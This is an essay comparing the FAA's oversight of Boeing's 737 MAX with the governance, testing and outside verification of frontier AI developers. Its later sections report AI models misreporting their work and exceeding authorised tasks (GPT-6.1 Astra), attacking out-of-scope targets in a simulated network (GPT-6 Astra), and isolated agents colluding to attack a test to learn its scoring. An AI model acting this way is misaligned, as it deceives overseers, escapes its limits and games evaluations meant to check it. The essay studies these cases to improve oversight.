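| Governance | Who decides, who can object, what reaches the board | Controls that exist on paper but fail in practice | Slowly |

Gomez and colleagues describe the credit-reporting company Equifax as an example of governance that was good on paper. It had risk registers and incident-response policies, but failed to fix known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017.

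Anthropic's risk reports are a step towards assessing the whole, because they consider models' capabilities, threats and safeguards together and include some models that only its staff use. Outside review could still recreate the FAA's problem, because Anthropic may give different sections of a report to different reviewers, provided that at least one reviewer sees each section. Specialists may well judge their own sections better, and dividing the report limits how much secret material any one outsider holds. But a reviewer who saw only the sensor, only the software or only the pilots' reaction times would have found little wrong with MCAS, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

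A developer can follow this lesson only in part for the models it sells, because it does not control the final product. Boeing knew how every MAX would leave the factory, but an AI company's customers connect its model to tools the company has never seen. The company can still test the most common setups and restrict the most dangerous ones. It does control the systems its own staff use, so it can follow the lesson fully there.

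### Pressure to release

The public evidence of release pressure at AI companies is less extensive than the record House investigators assembled on the MAX. It consists mainly of press reports, the companies' policies and a few admissions.

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. By then OpenAI relied more on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, so the shorter schedule did not necessarily mean less testing. Outsiders could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had dropped.

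Anthropic has described time pressure created by its own safety policy. The first version required new evaluations every three months, which the company later said had pushed teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. It finished one round three days late, which it said had allowed for better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The episode was minor, but it shows that a retesting deadline that is too short can reduce the quality of the tests.

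The written policies also account for competition. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as adopted in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if the overall level of risk does not rise. This condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the risk has risen.

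Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It now promises to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic is about to have, or already has, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

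A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

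Anthropic's reason for the change deserves to be taken seriously. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will be unable to do safety research on the best models. Boeing's managers could have made a weaker version of this argument about Airbus, but they could not have used it to relax a certification rule. Under Anthropic's policy, a tester's report of a dangerous result may lead to a discussion of what rivals are doing instead of stopping the release. If such comparisons play a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. This is a real check, because otherwise the chief executive and one other executive decide.

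### Releases that tests have stopped

The best evidence that internal testing can withstand pressure is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking with them.

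OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra must have been awkward, since it became public a day before the company's annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Mint adds that the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits, which suggests that the safety staff blocked something the product staff wanted.

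However, this model was fairly easy for a company to shelve. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so the faults that worried the safety staff also made the product worse. Regulators and the press were already watching OpenAI closely after the Hugging Face breach, and it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The shelving is little evidence of how a company would act in a harder case, such as a model that pleased every customer but also gave a few of them dangerous help with a weapon.

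OpenAI also slowed its work at two other points in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays". After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. These pauses were expensive and show that the company will act when something has gone wrong, but they mostly followed real breaches, much as the FAA's grounding followed the second crash. Tests also contributed to the August pause, by producing preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

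Tests can also limit a release without preventing it. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", its highest level for hacking ability, and at first offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. It planned to widen access over the following weeks. Limiting a release may be the most common effect of testing, but it has no real equivalent in the first MAX approval, since an airline could hardly have bought a restricted version of MCAS.

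These cases are a poor sample because companies tend to announce the releases they stop but not the worrying results they explain away.

### Protecting the testers

The Boeing unit members who reported undue pressure in 2016 at least had a formal duty to the FAA, and an AI company's testers have no equivalent duty. Pressure is most likely to matter where the evidence leaves room for judgement. For example, Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its thresholds had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

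Reporting lines matter because a tester's manager may also be responsible for the launch. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up an internal audit team that reports to the board and checks whether the company's controls work. Alongside the testers' own work, these auditors could check whether the testers had enough time, whether managers had altered their conclusions and whether the right results had reached the decision-makers. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of employees and outside specialists, because people may doubt that a purely internal team is independent. They also want former safety engineers to wait before auditing controls they helped design.

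Internal auditors usually can't stop a release, however, and neither can testers at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board normally receives the risk report and the staff's comments on it afterwards. A company could require the head of testing to sign off on each release and let the chief executive overrule that person only after giving the board written reasons. Congress now requires written reasons from senior FAA officials who decide appeals in certification disputes, and the same rule would cost an AI company almost nothing.

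Anthropic's arrangements for complaints are considerably better. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer both receives complaints and approves releases, so it matters that staff can also report to someone who does not answer to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, so many people could recognize and criticize a misleading public version.

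But all of these channels lead to other people at Anthropic, and Boeing's engineers had also raised their concerns internally. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally protected some employees of frontier developers who report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. Little of Boeing's silence about MCAS broke a rule, so a law that protected only reports of illegal conduct would have been of limited use there. SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester should qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not.

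A complaints channel works only if someone is willing to complain, so companies should also survey their testers. The FAA now requires aircraft manufacturers to survey their unit members anonymously each year about interference, but Anthropic's published governance commitments include no such survey. A useful one would ask testers whether anyone had pushed them to change a conclusion and whether they had had enough time. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in Boeing's much larger unit, because the group testing one kind of risk might have only ten people. An outside body could run the survey and combine results across teams or companies. It should also publish them, since Congress learned of Boeing's figures only because a whistleblower provided them.

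## Which lessons apply to those who oversee AI developers?

A developer can rerun its own evaluations and time its own staff, but outsiders still have to decide whether to believe the results. During 2026, legislators, the White House and developers proposed several arrangements for outside checking. The 737 MAX case helps in judging these proposals because the FAA already had much of what they would create. It had legal power over Boeing, an office devoted to supervising the company and the right to refuse approval, and it still missed the danger of MCAS.

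### Five tests from the aviation record

Five particular failures in the FAA's supervision of Boeing suggest what to look for in a scheme for overseeing AI developers:

1. The overseer should choose which findings to keep for itself, by how new and how dangerous each item is. The FAA chose largely from Boeing's descriptions, which made MCAS sound routine.
2. The developer should have to report changes. Boeing submitted no documents on the 2016 redesign of MCAS.
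3. The overseer should have enough skilled staff. The Boeing oversight office had too few experienced engineers for the size of the unit it supervised.
4. The overseer should repeat some of the developer's tests. The FAA could not repeat Boeing's 2012 simulator session on MCAS, because it did not know about it.
5. The overseer should widen or withdraw its trust by stated criteria. The FAA could not produce the criteria that Boeing had to meet to regain its certificate powers in 2023.

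An overseer could pass all five tests and still be wrong if it shared the AI developer's mistaken assumptions. FAA engineers, for example, shared Boeing's mistaken belief that pilots would react quickly.

### Laws already passed

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model,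 and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the Office uses them.

Much of the practical detail on complying with the EU AI Act is in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office a safety report on each model by the time the model is released. It must update the report if the reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It must normally have outside evaluators test the model, but it chooses them itself and may go without if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that refuses must still obey the Act, but the AI Office has to work out how it complies.

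US states have relied more on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, which California adopted first in SB 53 and New York followed in its amended RAISE Act. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

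Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 with SB 315 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state to require one, and DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws very similar apart from the audit. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

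The bigger limitation is that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The MAX might well have passed such an audit, since FAA engineers found no broken rule even after the Lion Air crash.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which follows the legislature's record. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the governor signed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states instead that the bill failed. It describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards, but the version that became law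 is much weaker.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to use one. If someone sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

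AB 1405, which became law on the same day, sets up a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars them only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company afterward therefore has a reason to please it, much as a Boeing unit member did.

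### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as still waiting in committee. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, in the following way:

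1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses verifiers that show they have an adequate plan and are independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires one and gives it access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are good enough.
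5. If the verifier decides that a change to the model or new information has made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must report this within seven days.

The bill would require the verifier to send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Boeing's unit members had to try to solve a problem inside the unit first, and the FAA often never heard of it. Under the bill, a developer's managers could not soften a finished report, though they could still argue with the verifier beforehand.

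The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Either MAX crash would have met this threshold. The standard is looser than aviation's because a verifier under the bill could accept a larger risk from a more useful model, whereas Boeing could not excuse a catastrophic failure by pointing to the fuel its new engines saved. Benefits and risks have no common unit, so a verifier that wanted to please its client could easily justify a favorable judgment.

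The bill also has an equivalent of grounding. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for that reason. The bill would bar states from enforcing their own rules on auditing developers, which would probably end the Illinois audit.

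### What the White House and the developers have promised

The White House has taken a lighter approach. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports on an executive order that provides for federal review of powerful models before their public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected. Thirty days might be enough for automated evaluations, but it is short for testing biological risks, which requires experts to spend many hours with a model.

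On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checking: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

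Two of these layers resemble the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend, and a company that sincerely adopted all four would be safer than one that relied on its testers alone. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories agreed, though, that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

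The developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it.

The closest parallel in aviation is the adviser the FAA must now assign to Boeing's unit members. Someone on site can hear about a change when the staff do, rather than months later in a report, and can notice when a test result makes people uncomfortable. But evaluators who work beside the same people for a year may start to share their assumptions. The strength of the pledges also depends on the terms the companies agree to. The most important term is probably whether an evaluator can report a concern to a public authority, or publish it, without the company's consent.

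### How the schemes score

In the table, "yes" means that a scheme requires something, and "partly" means that the scheme permits it or covers only some cases. The table includes the FAA after its 2020 reforms for comparison.

| Scheme | Keeps key findings | Learns of changes | Has skilled staff | Repeats tests | States criteria for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA since 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
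| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Partly | Unproven | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Partly | Unproven | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Unproven | No | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | Yes | Unproven | Partly | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | No | Unproven | Partly | No |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | No | Partly | Probably | Partly | No |

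None of the AI schemes clearly reserves key findings for the regulator. The EU's comes closest, because the AI Office can decide to evaluate a particular model itself. But the scheme reserves no findings for the Office, and a developer can release its model without waiting for the Office to make any.

The FRONTIER Act fails this test because the verifier would make the whole assessment and decide how often to report, based on how severe the risks are. The Commerce Department would make its own finding only when considering an emergency order. By contrast, the 2020 aviation law stops the FAA from delegating certification of a critical feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. A similar rule for AI might reserve for government staff any judgement that the developer calls uncertain, such as Anthropic's judgement about its threshold for novel weapons.

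The bill handles changes to models better. Its definition of a substantial modification includes adding a new feature or releasing a model's weights, so it could cover a new tool that leaves the weights untouched, which rules based only on training would miss. But the verifier gets information when it asks, so it might not know what to ask if it has not heard about a change. The developer must publish a report on a modified model, but can wait until the day it releases the model.

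The bill's score on repeating tests is higher than it deserves. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, and the FAA's experience strongly supports that power. But the developer or a licensed verifier would arrange the work, and the bill does not require a different verifier from the one that made the original finding, so the same firm could repeat its own assessment, which would add little.

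The FRONTIER Act's criteria would improve on aviation's. The Act lists the grounds on which a verifier must lose its licence, such as a misleading plan, a loss of independence or obsolete methods. An emergency order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. When the FAA returned Boeing's power to issue certificates after comparing inspections from alternate weeks, its announcement listed no such conditions. California scores "partly" because its criteria apply to verifiers, not developers.

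The staffing column is the least certain because it depends on hiring that has mostly not happened. Embedded evaluators are rated "probably" because some people already do this work, at METR and elsewhere, but not many. If the federal government, the EU, several states and every large developer start recruiting at once, they will compete for the same specialists.

### Who chooses the verifier

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers that judge them, which gives the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then have a strong reason to assess the risks closely, because their own money would be at stake. But insurers usually base prices on past losses, and AI has no long accident record. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than any policy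 would pay.

Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government lacks the expertise to do the job itself. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act draws on industry specialists' knowledge, capacity and competitive incentives, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. Fathom, which backed SB 813, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because the technology changes faster than any law. Fathom has an obvious interest in the idea, but the point about expertise is reasonable, and aviation authorities delegate for the same reason.

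The government's lack of expertise is a good reason to use private verifiers, but not to let developers choose their own. The Commerce Department could license those verifiers, assign them to developers at random and pay them from a fund that developers had to finance.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central pool and checked by repeating some of their measurements. These auditors reported much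 more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI, because judging whether a model could help with a weapon is harder than measuring smoke. Auditors would presumably be at least as tempted to please the client, since an uncertain judgement is easier to slant than a measurement.

A hypothetical example shows why repeat checks matter so much when the developer chooses its verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report makes the developer 25 percentage points more likely to switch to a rival. A harsh report then costs the verifier $5 million on average. Leniency raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would make the verifier lose its licence, worth $100 million, from 0.1% to 0.5%. That added risk costs the verifier only $400,000 on average, so it makes more money by being lenient.

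Suppose the government repeats a fifth of all assessments, chosen at random, and detects leniency half the time. A lenient verifier then faces an additional 10% chance of losing its licence. That added risk costs it $10 million on average, which makes honesty more profitable than leniency. The threat of losing a licence after a disaster does little by itself to deter leniency, because disasters are rare.

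Verifiers would face even less risk from the courts than from the licensing office under the FRONTIER Act. A victim could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be held liable. Few developers would be big enough to need a verifier, so losing one client would hurt a verifier's business. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are and to recommend changes. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, while the market was still forming, but any changes would depend on Congress or the Commerce Department.

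### What outsiders have found

The argument about government expertise is also less decisive than it was, because some governments have built up that expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had switched off the model's filters against hacking and put it in a simulated network. In some runs, the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked to, and did so more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

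OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability. The institute's test added evidence that the model would sometimes use that ability where nobody had told it to. The test does not show what customers would experience, since the filters were off and the network was simulated. It still illustrates why an overseer should run its own tests, because a developer that tests only how capable its model is can miss how the model behaves. The institute could run this test only because OpenAI voluntarily gave it the model with the filters off.

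OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, and METR's investigation gave outsiders a second account of it. METR found that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that many of them had joined the attack. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them, and less to steal the answers. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack, and a company that assumed ordinary cheating might have fixed the wrong problem.

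METR described its investigation as brief, and it presumably depended on records that OpenAI chose to share. The NTSB can investigate a crash without Boeing's permission and compel a manufacturer to hand over evidence. No American agency is permanently responsible for investigating AI accidents in the same way. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn of a serious incident mainly from the company that caused it.
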